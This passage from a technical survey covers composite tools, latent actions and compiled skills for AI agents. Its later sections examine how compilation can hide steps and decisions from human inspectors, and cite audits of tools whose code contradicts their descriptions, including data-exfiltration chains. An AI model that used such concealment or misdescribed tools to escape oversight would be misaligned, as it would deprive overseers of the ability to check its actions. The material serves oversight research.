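Chunks and HiMAQ's codes commit the agent to every action in advance. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of latent action that still responds to each observation. The researchers started with a network trained to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. Each expert visited coloured squares in a particular order, but the recordings did not include its goals.

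To predict well, the network had to work out where the expert was heading. Each layer of such a network adds its results to a running vector, called the residual stream, that later layers read. In the grid world, a simple classifier could recover the expert's current subgoal from this stream. The researchers then trained a separate controller for each subgoal, this time using the correct labels. A controller is a matrix U that changes the stream e halfway through the network:

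e ← e + Ue

For example, when the "blue" controller is switched on, the network steers the agent toward blue. Switching on several controllers in the right order solved new, longer tasks without retraining the network.

The next step was to find the controllers without labels. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the original network and added a second one, the metacontroller. While it trains, the metacontroller reads the whole of a recorded run, including the part still to come, and proposes a new code z̃ at every step. A gate β between 0 and 1 decides how much of the proposal to accept:

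z = β · z̃ + (1 − β) · (previous z)

If the previous code is 2 and the proposal is 10, a gate of 0 keeps 2, a gate of 1 switches to 10, and a gate of 0.25 gives 4. A decoder turns the resulting code z into the matrix U. Training improves how well the steered network predicts the expert's next action, with a penalty that limits how much information the codes can carry about the future.

After training, the gate stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped to almost 1 when the expert changed subgoal, so it serves as an option's termination rule. No term in the training objective discouraged switching, whereas option-critic needed a deliberation cost to keep its options from shrinking to a single step. The steered network serves as the option's policy. Execution is closed-loop because the network receives a new observation at every step and uses it to choose the next move or joint torque.

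Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to choose codes instead of individual actions, a method the researchers call internal RL. The policy uses only past information and replaces the part of the metacontroller that read ahead. It picks a code each time the gate opens. The reward for completing the task changes only this policy.

### Testing internal RL

The first test was a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and four walls. The recordings showed experts visiting six colours as three subgoals, each a pair of colours in a fixed order. The agent then had to visit 12 colours, or six subgoals, within 100 moves. In the second test, the network controlled the torque on eight joints of an ant simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. After training on recordings with three colours, the ant had to reach four in order on a 4 × 4 grid within 500 steps. In both tests, stepping on a wrong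 colour ended the attempt, and the agent earned a single reward for finishing the whole sequence.

The standard fine-tuning baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in language-model training. It started from the same kind of pretrained network but explored by varying individual actions. The chance of completing the task this way was about one in a million, so GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. If each code led reliably to one of the grid's four subgoals, an agent choosing codes at random would find the right sequence of six on average once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

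Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments. GRPO failed to learn within a million episodes, as did CompILE, an earlier method that also finds composite actions in unlabelled recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues ran each method 30 times, using ten pretrained networks with three metacontrollers each.

Two variants help to explain the result. In one, the gate was always fully open, so the policy had to choose a new code at every step. This agent succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, probably because the reward was hard to trace to any one of its many choices. In the other, the original network kept training alongside the metacontroller instead of staying frozen. The gate then usually opened only once, at the start, and a single code covered the whole run, similar to the failure in option-critic where one option takes over the task. This agent's success rate stayed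 near zero.

The experiments favoured the method in several ways. The researchers built both environments from subgoals, and the recordings came from experts who moved cleanly from one subgoal to the next. If behaviour lacks such recurring parts, the metacontroller may have nothing useful to find. Each environment had one test task, which put familiar subgoals into a longer sequence, so the agent never had to invent a new one. The single reward at the end was also the hardest case for GRPO, and a reward for each correct colour would have given it a learning signal much earlier.

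Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of the advantage because the set-up was highly controlled, with networks trained from scratch on these tasks alone. They propose reasoning in large language models as a next test. Nobody has a list of the correct subgoals for that kind of reasoning, so it would be much harder to check whether the gate opens at sensible moments.

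## How language-model agents turn repeated tool calls into single tools

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes the name of a tool with its arguments, such as a search function and the words to search for. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then chooses another tool or answers. Each tool call is a primitive action, and each round of the loop is a decision point.

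Each round costs more than the last because the model rereads everything so far. Suppose the instructions and request take up 5,000 tokens and each call, with its result, adds 1,000. A task with four calls takes five rounds, including one for the answer, and the model reads 5,000 + 6,000 + 7,000 + 8,000 + 9,000 = 35,000 tokens. If one function replaces the first two calls and adds 1,000 tokens, the total falls to 26,000. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but each round still adds to the bill and the waiting time, and gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

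### Merging calls that many tasks share

*Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (Abuzakuk, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company assistant that can search for employees, fetch documents and send email. To send a copy of Alice's passport to HR, the model first calls SEARCH_EMPLOYEE to get her identifier, then GET_DOCUMENT to fetch the passport. It starts with the same two calls when asked to summarise Bob's latest performance review. The paper proposes replacing them with a composite tool, or "meta-tool", named GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT. This tool runs the search and passes the identifier straight to the second call, so the model makes one choice instead of two.

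Their method, Agent Workflow Optimization (AWO), looks for such sequences in logs:

1. Record the tool calls from many runs and join them into a graph, where each link leads from one state to the next.
2. Merge states that are equivalent for the agent's purposes.
3. Count the runs that follow each link.
4. Start a new tool from the busiest link, and keep adding the next call as long as more than half of the runs continue that way.
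5. Write the function and add it to the agent's existing tools.

Suppose 100 runs find an employee, fetch a document and then make another call. If 60 of them look up an email address next, AWO adds that lookup to the tool. If only 40 do, and the other 60 are split among different calls, the tool ends after fetching the document.

The second step depends on human experts, who decide which differences don't matter. For example, an agent can usually read two documents in either order, and a user's ID number doesn't change the procedure. In AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine applications such as Gmail and Spotify, rules like these reduced one graph from 2,428 states to 249. Abuzakuk and colleagues also had a language model write the merging rules, but it could not merge whole paths as an expert had. It could also produce thousands of rules, too many to check easily.

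The resulting tools were simple. Each of the five for AppWorld looks up a password and logs in to one application. For VisualWebArena, a benchmark of mock websites, the researchers built two per site, one for searching and one for posting a comment or review. None of these tools makes a difficult decision, since the model writes the search terms or the comment before it calls the tool. The researchers could not reasonably convert many other common AppWorld sequences into functions.

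| Benchmark | Model | Change in model calls | Success without meta-tools | Success with meta-tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | GPT 5.1 | −11.9% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −7.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS 120B | +4.2% | 14.3% | 16.1% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT 5.1 | −5.6% | 20.9% | 21.5% |
| VisualWebArena | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −10.2% | 25.0% | 29.2% |
| VisualWebArena (Reddit tasks, text only) | GPT-OSS 120B | +19.0% | 6.1% | 10.9% |

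GPT 5.1 and Claude made fewer calls when they had meta-tools, and their costs fell by 4% to 15%. GPT-OSS made more calls because it often failed to account for its earlier actions and used a meta-tool again. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute Claude's lower success on AppWorld to chance. Claude completed six fewer of the 168 tasks, but GPT 5.1 completed only six more, so its gain could equally be due to chance.

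The savings on VisualWebArena are also hard to credit entirely to the tools. Claude used a meta-tool in only 16% of tasks, yet it averaged 1.1 fewer steps across all tasks. The tools would have had to save almost seven steps in each task where Claude used them to account for that. GPT 5.1 saved about one step in tasks where it used them. The AppWorld figures are more convincing because both models used the login tools in 98% of tasks. However, the researchers found the tools in runs of the same benchmarks they used for testing, so savings on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

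### Keeping composite tools small

In *AgentSM*, Biswal, Lei and colleagues (2026) built composite tools for an agent that answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. One composite tool reads a file of background information and then a description of the database, which are often the agent's first two steps.

AgentSM merges a sequence of tools if the share of past runs containing it reaches a set threshold. A run counts once however often it repeats the sequence, so a single repetitive run can't create a tool. All the calls must belong to the same phase of work, such as exploring the database or checking the answer, and any tool the agent uses in several phases stays separate. AgentSM also limits the size of a merged tool, so that the tools don't all merge into one. The paper gives no value for the threshold or the maximum size.

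Limiting the size of a tool lets the agent skip steps that only some tasks need. On one database, the agent searched for relevant tables in only 30% of questions. A large tool that always ran this search would waste time on the other 70% and add irrelevant text for the model to read.

AgentSM correctly answered 44.8% of the 547 questions in the Spider 2.0 Lite benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary coding agent using the same model. It took 16.4 steps per question instead of 18.1 but read about 300,000 tokens instead of 200,000, even though the paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in token use. The extra tokens probably come from another part of the system, which gives the model records of earlier runs.

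Removing only the composite tools isolates their effect better. On a sample of 75 questions, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 16.2%, and the average number of steps rose from 16.0 to 20.8. Biswal and colleagues point out that an agent taking more steps is more likely to reach its step limit before it answers. Even so, the drop is surprisingly large. Without composite tools, the system did worse than the ordinary coding agent did on the full benchmark, so the sample may exaggerate the tools' value.

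### Finding out which calls depend on each other

AWO and AgentSM both look for calls that often occur together, but an agent may repeatedly make two calls in the same order even when the second doesn't need the first. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which one call depends on an earlier one only if it uses a value that only the earlier call could have supplied. For example, GET_DOCUMENT depends on SEARCH_EMPLOYEE if it uses an identifier that only SEARCH_EMPLOYEE could have supplied.

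On 3,350 travel-planning dialogues with known dependencies, a simplified version of the rule was right 93% of the time and found 94% of the dependencies. Treating every call as dependent on the previous call was right 58% of the time, and counting only pairs that recurred often raised this to 62%. The rule had an advantage because it used information about where the same value reappeared, while the other two methods used only the order of the calls. When several earlier calls could have produced a value, the rule selected the most recent one. Selecting one at random instead reduced its precision to 40%.

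TraceCompiler then classifies each argument by origin: a constant, user input, a copy of an earlier result, a value that code can calculate from other values, or a choice that needs the model. Only the last kind requires a model call when the workflow runs. TraceCompiler also handles repeated calls according to their purpose. It keeps all seven searches for seven different songs, treats repeated login attempts with corrected details as one login, and turns calls for pages 0, 1 and 2 of the same list into a loop.

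In one example, three recorded runs requested money through the payment app Venmo, using 34 calls in total. TraceCompiler reduced these to 11, assuming the user was already logged in. Two runs had found the recipient in the Venmo friends list and the third in the phone's contacts, but the logs didn't show why. TraceCompiler therefore left that choice to the model, since a wrong choice could send the request to a stranger.

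El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow on each run in turn, allowing it only the ways of finding a recipient that had appeared in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came in the case where the recipient was only in the phone's contacts, a source neither other run had used. The workflow stopped there without requesting any money. For this test, they replaced the model's choice with hand-written rules, so the score doesn't measure the compiler alone.

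In another example, the agent had to update a Spotify playlist using the songs on a to-do list. The logs did not show whether it had added or removed the songs, and TraceCompiler produced no workflow. Counting how many runs shared each step would not have caught the problem, because the ambiguous step appeared in every run.

### Compiling written skills

A compiler can also start from a skill's written instructions instead of from logs. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that the model opens when a task calls for it. Anthropic developed a common format for these folders, the Agent Skills standard, which moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones reports over 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. These figures are for skill folders, not compiled action sequences.

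A model can misread a skill or skip one of its steps. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by turning the order of steps, the conditions and the prohibitions in a skill into code. In one example, a skill for handling medical data, the agent must check that another company has signed the required agreement before sending it health information. SIGIL's code makes this check and blocks the transfer if there is no agreement. Deciding whether text contains health information takes judgement, so the code calls the model for that decision.

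What SIGIL compiles depends on the kind of operation. If the skill supplies a script or tool for a step, the code runs it. If the step requires interpretation, the code calls the model for an answer. If the skill leaves a whole subtask open, such as a specialist review, the code passes it to an agent.

On 11 skills where following the procedure is essential, four models satisfied an average of 26% to 54% of the requirements when they read the instructions themselves. With programs compiled by Claude Opus 5, all four scored 100%. GPT-5 did the scoring and could take the program's structure into account. A model can also score 100% and still make wrong judgements. For example, if the model fails to recognise health information, the program may skip the check and send the data. Not counting compilation, three of the models used 21% to 45% fewer tokens with the programs, but Llama-3.1-8B used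 more than twice as many because it completed steps it had previously skipped.

### Compiling after one completed run

In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compile skills into programs before it had seen the task done. On 58 of 84 tasks, compiling and running the programs used more tokens than following the skill. The programs relied on guesses about details that the model could only learn by doing the task. In 32 tasks a program visibly failed and the model had to recover. In ten others a program returned a wrong answer without an error, and nine of these tasks scored zero.

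SkillCache waits until the agent has completed the task once. A compiler, itself a language-model agent, then reads the log and removes failed attempts. It combines neighbouring steps that need no judgement into programs and turns values that depend on the request into arguments. Steps that need judgement or a new observation stay as written instructions. A program may make a decision only if it compares the same information in the same way as the original run did. Otherwise, it lists the candidates for the model to choose from.

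SkillCache then replays the programs in a fresh copy of the environment, and the compiler gets up to three attempts to produce a version that works. When the agent reuses the result, called a capsule, the programs run one after another, and control returns to the model only when a program needs a value, a step needs judgement or a program fails. After a failure, which happened in 11 of 481 runs, the model does that step itself and the other steps stay compiled.

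In capsules that contained programs, 89% of the steps ran as code with Sonnet 4.6 and 74% with Opus 4.8. Ni and colleagues tested the capsules on 87 tasks by repeating the original requests.

| Result of repeating a request | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved by giving the model the log of the first run | 54% | 49% |
| Tokens saved by giving it a written procedure | 67% | 52% |
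| Tokens saved by SkillCache | 81% | 74% |
| Average score, first run | 0.538 | 0.692 |
| Average score with SkillCache | 0.546 | 0.690 |

The model saves much of the effort by not working out the procedure again, and running it as code saves more. Across all tasks, compilation broke even after 1.1 reuses with Sonnet and 1.5 with Opus.

Repeating an identical request is the easiest test, so Ni and colleagues also made 66 altered requests, with new data, renamed files or different wording. Capsules saved 82% of tokens with Sonnet and 72% with Opus, and average scores did not fall. These requests came only from tasks the agent had originally solved. Even so, three of Sonnet's capsules had hard-coded a value from the original request and gave wrong answers when it changed. The replay can't detect this error because it uses the original values.

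The compiler gets no information about whether the first run succeeded. Scores hardly changed on the repeated requests, so SkillCache probably preserved many failed procedures as well as successful ones. Models could also use capsules that other models had written.

Code that worked once may also fail later because a website has changed, so a step can be unsuitable for compilation even when it needs no judgement. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) therefore keeps written instructions for every step and adds code only when enough past runs support it. Checks before and after each step test whether the page is in the expected state. If a check fails, the model follows the written instructions instead. The system removes code that needs too many repairs.

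SKILL.nb solved 53.7% of the web tasks in the WebArena-Verified benchmark, 3.9 percentage points more than the next best method. Over three further runs, it retained 91.7% of the tasks it had first solved, 15.5 points more than the next best method.

### How composite tools differ from macros

Like a macro, a composite tool runs several primitive actions when the agent chooses it once. AWO and AgentSM find these tools by counting sequences in logs, without using reward to select them, much as Durugkar and colleagues did with Atari play.

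Strictly speaking, GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT is not a macro. A macro such as R R U always makes the same three moves, while this tool takes arguments, so it can fetch Alice's passport or Bob's review. The order of its two calls is fixed, but the second uses the result of the first, so execution is not fully open-loop. The identifier passed between the calls is now hidden from the model, which removes a chance to catch a search that found the wrong Alice.

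Code that branches is even closer to an option. SIGIL's program for medical data either sends the data or stops, depending on the result of the agreement check, so it has something like a policy and a termination rule. A tool's description specifies when the model should use it, but unlike an initiation set, it doesn't prevent the model from using the tool in the wrong situation.

A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn the value of a new macro by trying it, whereas a language model can use a new tool as soon as it reads the tool's description. The macro also changes how the reinforcement-learning agent explores, while the tool mainly reduces how many rounds of calling tools and reading results the language model needs.

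Adding tools still raises the utility problem, because the model has to process their descriptions in every round. If a description is 100 tokens long and a task takes 15 rounds, the description adds 1,500 tokens per task, whether or not the model uses the tool. A tool that saves 10,000 tokens per task when used reduces total token use only if the model uses it in more than 15% of tasks.

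## What compiled actions hide from an inspector

Compilation saves an agent work by packing several steps into one choice, but it can leave an inspector with less to check. The inspector might be a developer reading a log, a user deciding whether to approve an action, or a marketplace reviewing a tool before publishing it. Composite actions can hide four things from an inspector, and expanding the actions into primitive ones reveals only some of the four.

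### Four kinds of loss

The simplest thing a composite action can hide is the separate calls it makes. If software logs only the actions an agent chooses, GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT, the composite tool that finds an employee and fetches a file, takes up one line instead of two. An inspector can recover every step of a true macro by expanding it with the definitions the agent was using at the time. With the macros from the grid example, M2 M2 M1 D expands to R R U R R U R R D. A tool that takes arguments or branches is harder to expand. To find out which file it fetched, the inspector needs its inputs and the result of the search, which can't be recovered from the tool's code if they weren't logged.

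Compilation also removes decisions. When a model calls SEARCH_EMPLOYEE as a separate step, it reads the result and may write a sentence about which Alice it has found before it asks for the passport. A user who approves each call can stop it there. In the composite tool, code passes the identifier directly to the second call, so neither the model nor the user can intervene. Expanding the tool shows both calls but no reasoning between them, because the model did none. Records of the runs the tool was compiled from may show why the sequence made sense in those cases, but not whether it makes sense in this one.

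Removing a decision can also make behaviour easier to check. SIGIL compiles written skills into code, and in its medical-data example the code blocks the transfer unless the other company has signed an agreement. An inspector can read that rule before the program runs. If the model is given the same rule as written instructions, the inspector has to check each run to see whether the model followed it.

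A latent action has no written steps. In HiMAQ, the codebook method for a simulated hand, an inspector can run the decoder from one starting position and list the resulting commands, but the list holds only for that position. The steered network that Kobayashi and colleagues trained responds to every new observation, so its steps don't exist until the agent takes them. Even the designers can learn what a code does only by watching it. The symbols that LAR adds to a language model's vocabulary are easier to interpret, because each one replaced a known phrase that anyone with the list of replacements can look up.

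Finally, a name or description may not match what the item does. According to *SkillScope* (2026), an agent usually picks a skill by its name and description, then loads the instructions, and only then runs any scripts. If the description is wrong, both the model and a user who approves the choice act on false information. Expanding the skill reveals the error if someone reads the code or a record of the calls it made, but a log that contains only the name repeats the error.

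### How large an expansion can get

Suppose a first-level macro joins two primitive actions, and each higher-level macro joins two macros from the level below. A second-level macro then runs four primitive actions, and a tenth-level macro runs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A person who spends five seconds on each action would need about 85 minutes to read the full expansion.

Logging the expansion adds little work for the computer, since the agent has to carry out all 1,024 actions anyway. If each level repeats the one below it twice, the structure consists of ten definitions with two entries each, and an inspector can check those 20 entries instead of reading every action. This shortcut works only if a macro does the same thing every time. A tool whose code contains ten independent yes-or-no checks can run in 1,024 different ways, and the record of one run shows only one of them.

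Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made a more general argument about expansion. It concerns how an AI system stores and processes information, not how it acts, but nested actions have the same structure. He expects efficient systems to use concepts that people lack, so that one word of their internal language might take many paragraphs of English to explain. In his example, the basic units are snippets of text that a person can read in five seconds. The system learns to compress a message of up to 1,000 snippets into one symbol. It then learns a richer language, in which one symbol can stand for up to 1,000 of the earlier symbols. One of these richer symbols can unpack into a million snippets, which would take 58 days to read without a break. Each further round multiplies the length by up to 1,000.

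Christiano replies that nobody should have to unpack a symbol fully. The system learns an encoder, which compresses a message, and a decoder, which reverses the compression. A person can train both without understanding the symbols, by judging whether the decoded message is a good enough copy of the original. The person can judge an operation on symbols the same way, by decoding its input and output.

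For richer languages, the person needs help from AI. They call on a first AI system many times, with each call handling a small piece of text, to train a second system that works directly in the compressed language. They then use the second system to train a third. At each stage, they have to unpack only one level of compression. Christiano sees no basic obstacle to this, but he doesn't claim it would work in practice. One weakness is that compression discards details the person didn't expect to need, so oversight at the highest level depends on every earlier judgement about which details were safe to discard.

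People can already check ordinary macros one level at a time by reading their definitions. Christiano's proposal matters more for latent actions, which have no definitions to read. It requires a decoder whose output people can judge, and they could hardly judge a list of joint commands for a robot hand.

### When names are easier to follow than steps

Klissarov and colleagues argue the opposite, that a hierarchy can make an agent easier to understand. If a robot is finding its way through a building, most people would learn very little from a complete log of the forces at its joints, but they could follow and correct a plan such as "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". Klissarov and colleagues grant that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret. They compare these methods to layers of abstraction in a computer program, which can reveal the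 broader picture but also obscure important details.

An option's name is most reliable when a person chose the goal and can test whether the agent reaches it. AgentOWL's options meet this condition because each pursues a goal that researchers had listed. The options in Wayfarer, the Atari agent, had no names, and Lintunen and Machado had to watch where one of them went to learn that it led to the gun in *Private Eye*. Labeling it "fetch the gun" would be a guess based on the runs they had seen, and the option might do something else in another room.

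How much detail an inspector needs also depends on what they want to know. "Descend to the first floor" is enough to tell whether the robot is heading for the right floor, but someone investigating why it knocked a person over on the stairs needs to know how it moved.

The records of language-model agents can be as hard to read as joint forces. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes them as long, messy text not designed for human readers. The paper gives a standard list of 10 kinds of action, such as planning and retrieval, divided into 46 narrower kinds and 120 examples. A program uses a language model to attach these labels to an agent's record. In a 13-turn run where an agent tried to fix a software bug, "stumble" marks the turn where it noticed that a fix had failed, and "pinpoint" marks the turn where it found the cause.

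Two of the researchers independently labelled 50 sentences about agent behaviour from published papers. Their agreement was 0.87 for the 10 broad kinds but 0.72 for the narrower ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even careful readers therefore disagree more as labels become more specific. But these labels don't change the original text, so a reader who doubts one can check the passage it refers to. A reader can check a composite action's name in the same way only if the software keeps the action's steps.

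### A comparison with practised skills in people

Psychologists have described a similar loss in people. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), John Anderson proposed that learners start by working through facts about a task one at a time. Practice then leads to what he called knowledge compilation, in which rules applied one after another merge into a single rule, and facts the learner used to recall become part of that rule. Someone who has dialled the same telephone number many times can dial it without first recalling the digits.

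In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can describe what they attend to as they work. In a well-practised skill, the intermediate steps no longer pass through attention, so people can't report them. If asked to explain afterwards, they may give a plausible reconstruction instead of a memory.

The comparison with a practised typist best fits the decisions the model no longer makes. If a user asks why the agent fetched this Alice's passport and not another's, any explanation the model gives would be invented, because code passed on the identifier. The comparison fails for the steps themselves. A typist has no log of each step, but software can record every call a composite tool makes, whether or not the model reads the results, and an inspector can read the tool's code.

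### Audits of published tools and skills

Researchers have measured one part of this problem on a large scale, the mismatch between descriptions and contents. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied tools that developers offer through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets language models find and call tools on outside servers. A model choosing among these tools can read their names, input formats and descriptions, but not their code.

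The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and 17,030 of the tools had descriptions. In 1,907 of those (11.2%), the description did not match the code. About 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the code could do. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out side effects.

According to its description, one tool asked for the user's approval before placing an order on a trading exchange, but its code placed the order directly. An inspector who trusted the description would wrongly believe that a decision point remained. Another tool supposedly converted PDF files on the user's computer, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

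A language model made these comparisons. People then checked 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed, and found eight wrongly flagged and five wrongly passed. If those error rates held across the whole collection, there would be about 80 false alarms and 380 missed mismatches, because the model passed far more tools than it flagged. The true share of mismatches is therefore probably somewhat higher than 11.2%.

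Wu, Li and Liu (2026) audited 49,943 skills in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* and found mismatches in 80%. They used a much stricter test, which counted any difference between what a skill declared and what its code and instructions could do, based on a list of 29 capabilities such as reading files or using passwords. A skill fails if it declares a permission it never needs or reads passwords without declaring it. Just over half of the differences were undeclared capabilities. A classifier attributed 81% of the differences it labelled to oversight and 19% to hostile intent. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe the rates as estimates and the suspicious skills as candidates for review.

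Many skills have no declaration for an inspector to compare with what they can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A skill's header can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header included a list, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. In at least one major agent, the list doesn't restrict the skill and only lets the agent use the listed tools without asking for confirmation.

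Running a skill once does not reliably show what it does, because a single run follows only a few of the possible paths through the code. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills could run system commands, but saw only about one in twelve do so during a test run. Some of those commands may have come from the agent that ran the test.

These audits cover published tools and skills in general, not ones that a program compiled from repeated calls. They show that a description is weak evidence of what a tool or skill does, but not whether compilation makes that evidence weaker. A description that a compiler generates from the code might be more accurate than one written by a busy developer.

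### How well people check an agent's record

To test compilation directly, researchers would show reviewers the same runs in two forms, one with composite actions and one with every primitive action, and count the errors they found. The closest studies compare ways of displaying a record. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies with an agent that used a web browser to carry out tasks and answer questions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

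In the first study, participants worked with a detailed list of the agent's steps, grouped under short summaries. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed. In a food-ordering task, the list showed three items added to the basket when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it. A detailed log is therefore not enough to catch errors if its entries describe what the agent meant to do instead of what happened.

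The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct and could open the full list of steps at any time.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
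| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart most resembles a list of composite actions, since it gives the main steps and omits how the agent carried them out. It was also the least effective at exposing wrong answers. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. However, each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of the difference may come from question difficulty.

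In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full list of steps and compared this display with the list alone. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a list detailed enough to reveal errors overwhelms people, while a summary can hide those errors.

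A well-organised display helps people find facts about an agent's run. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that eight test participants answered 93% of questions correctly with a structured display and 80% with a plain dashboard. The questions were about facts such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Looking up such facts is easier than noticing an error nobody has pointed out.

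Outside the lab, people may not read much of the record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described checking their agents by sampling and rules of thumb instead of full review. A shorter list of named actions might be better for them than a complete list they never open. The claim that compilation makes agents harder to oversee rests more on argument than on measurement, since none of these studies settles it.

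### Recording and checking primitive actions

The most direct remedy is to log each primitive call under the composite action that made it, with its arguments and result. An inspector can then read the names first and open the steps where something looks wrong. This restores steps missing from the log and can expose a misleading description, but it can't supply reasons where no decision was made. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may record that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient. It also warns that keeping everything can expose private data to developers and auditors who don't need it. It proposes keeping one record of each action and giving different readers different views of it, all tied to the same identifier.

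A log helps only after the harm is done. To prevent harm, the system can check permissions at every primitive call instead of once for the composite tool. The document store would then check whether the agent may open this particular passport, even if the user had already approved GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT. The software that runs the call should make this check, because other software may ignore a skill's own list of tools. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) points out that Claude Code applies such a list when it authorises tools, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it.

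*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Scala compiler to check actions that a model writes as code. With the strictest settings, the code can use only the tools and data that the surrounding program provides. The compiler checks each piece of code as a whole before any of it runs. In one example, the model writes code that would subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and then return text where the program needs a number. The compiler rejects the code, so the balance stays at 100.

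The code can call the model again for part of the task. The compiler checks the new code too, but only when the program reaches that call, and by then earlier steps may have had effects. These checks don't catch every mistake. If a search finds the wrong Alice, the compiler accepts her identifier because it has the right form. The system solved 76% of 392 tasks on a benchmark for agents that use tools, about as many as an ordinary agent.

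Checking calls one by one can also miss harm that comes from their combination. A skill may have good reasons to read a password and to contact a website, but not to send the password to the website. Wu and colleagues classified about 2,000 of the differences they found as chains that collect data and send it out. Inspectors therefore need to follow data from one call to the next. The Scala compiler can restrict these flows as well.

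Automatic checks can restore some of the lost decisions. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes skills with conditions that must hold before and after they run. For example, GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT could require the search to return exactly one Alice, and otherwise hand the choice back to the model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system that asks a person to approve every irreversible call while a skill is unverified, and asks less often once the skill has passed more checks.

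An inspector also needs the version of the tool that the agent used. If a developer changes GET_EMPLOYEE_AND_DOCUMENT in March, the new code doesn't show what the tool did in February. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) proposes keeping a skill's code, instructions and tests together under version control. The log can then record the version number with each call.

The version number is not enough if the skill relies on outside software that can change without notice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) therefore advises developers to specify an exact version of every package they use. In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, 2,871 skills depended on outside software, and 99% of these had at least one package with no exact version specified.

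For a latent action, the log would have to include the code the agent chose, the state in which the action started, and a saved copy of the network. An inspector can then rerun a fixed-length decoder like HiMAQ's and recover the same commands. If the network responds to observations, the log must also include every observation it received during the action. Rerunning the network shows what the agent did, but the inspector still has to try the code in other states to work out what it means.

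## Passing macro-actions to newly trained agents

A macro is a written list of steps, which makes it easy to inspect and to pass to a new agent. An agent with the same primitive actions can use the list without its predecessor's network weights, whereas a latent action is useless without the network that decodes it into movement. Garcia and colleagues found that compressed macros can help agents on related tasks, as did Boussif and colleagues. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Reusability and Transferability of Macro Actions for Reinforcement Learning*, also tested transfer between learning algorithms. They gave macros to untrained agents that either used a different algorithm or faced a harder version of the task. These agents received only a list of actions and had to learn when to use it.

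### A genetic search for macros

Chang and colleagues found their macros with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with eight random macros, each two primitive actions long.
2. For each macro, train a new agent for 5 million steps with that macro added to its primitive actions. The macro's score is the agent's average reward over its last 100 episodes.
3. Keep the eight macros with the highest scores so far.
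4. Make eight new macros from randomly chosen survivors. Five get an extra random action at the end, and three have their first action replaced by a random one.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after scoring 50 macros.

Every agent starts untrained, and the search discards it after recording its score, so only the macro carries over to later agents. Each agent gets a single macro because with a set it would be unclear which one was responsible for the score. The search therefore can't find macros that work well together. *Composing Synergistic Macro Actions for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) addresses this problem.

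A generation here is one round of the search. The table shows the surviving macros' average score in the Atari game Breakout, from separate searches with A2C and PPO agents.

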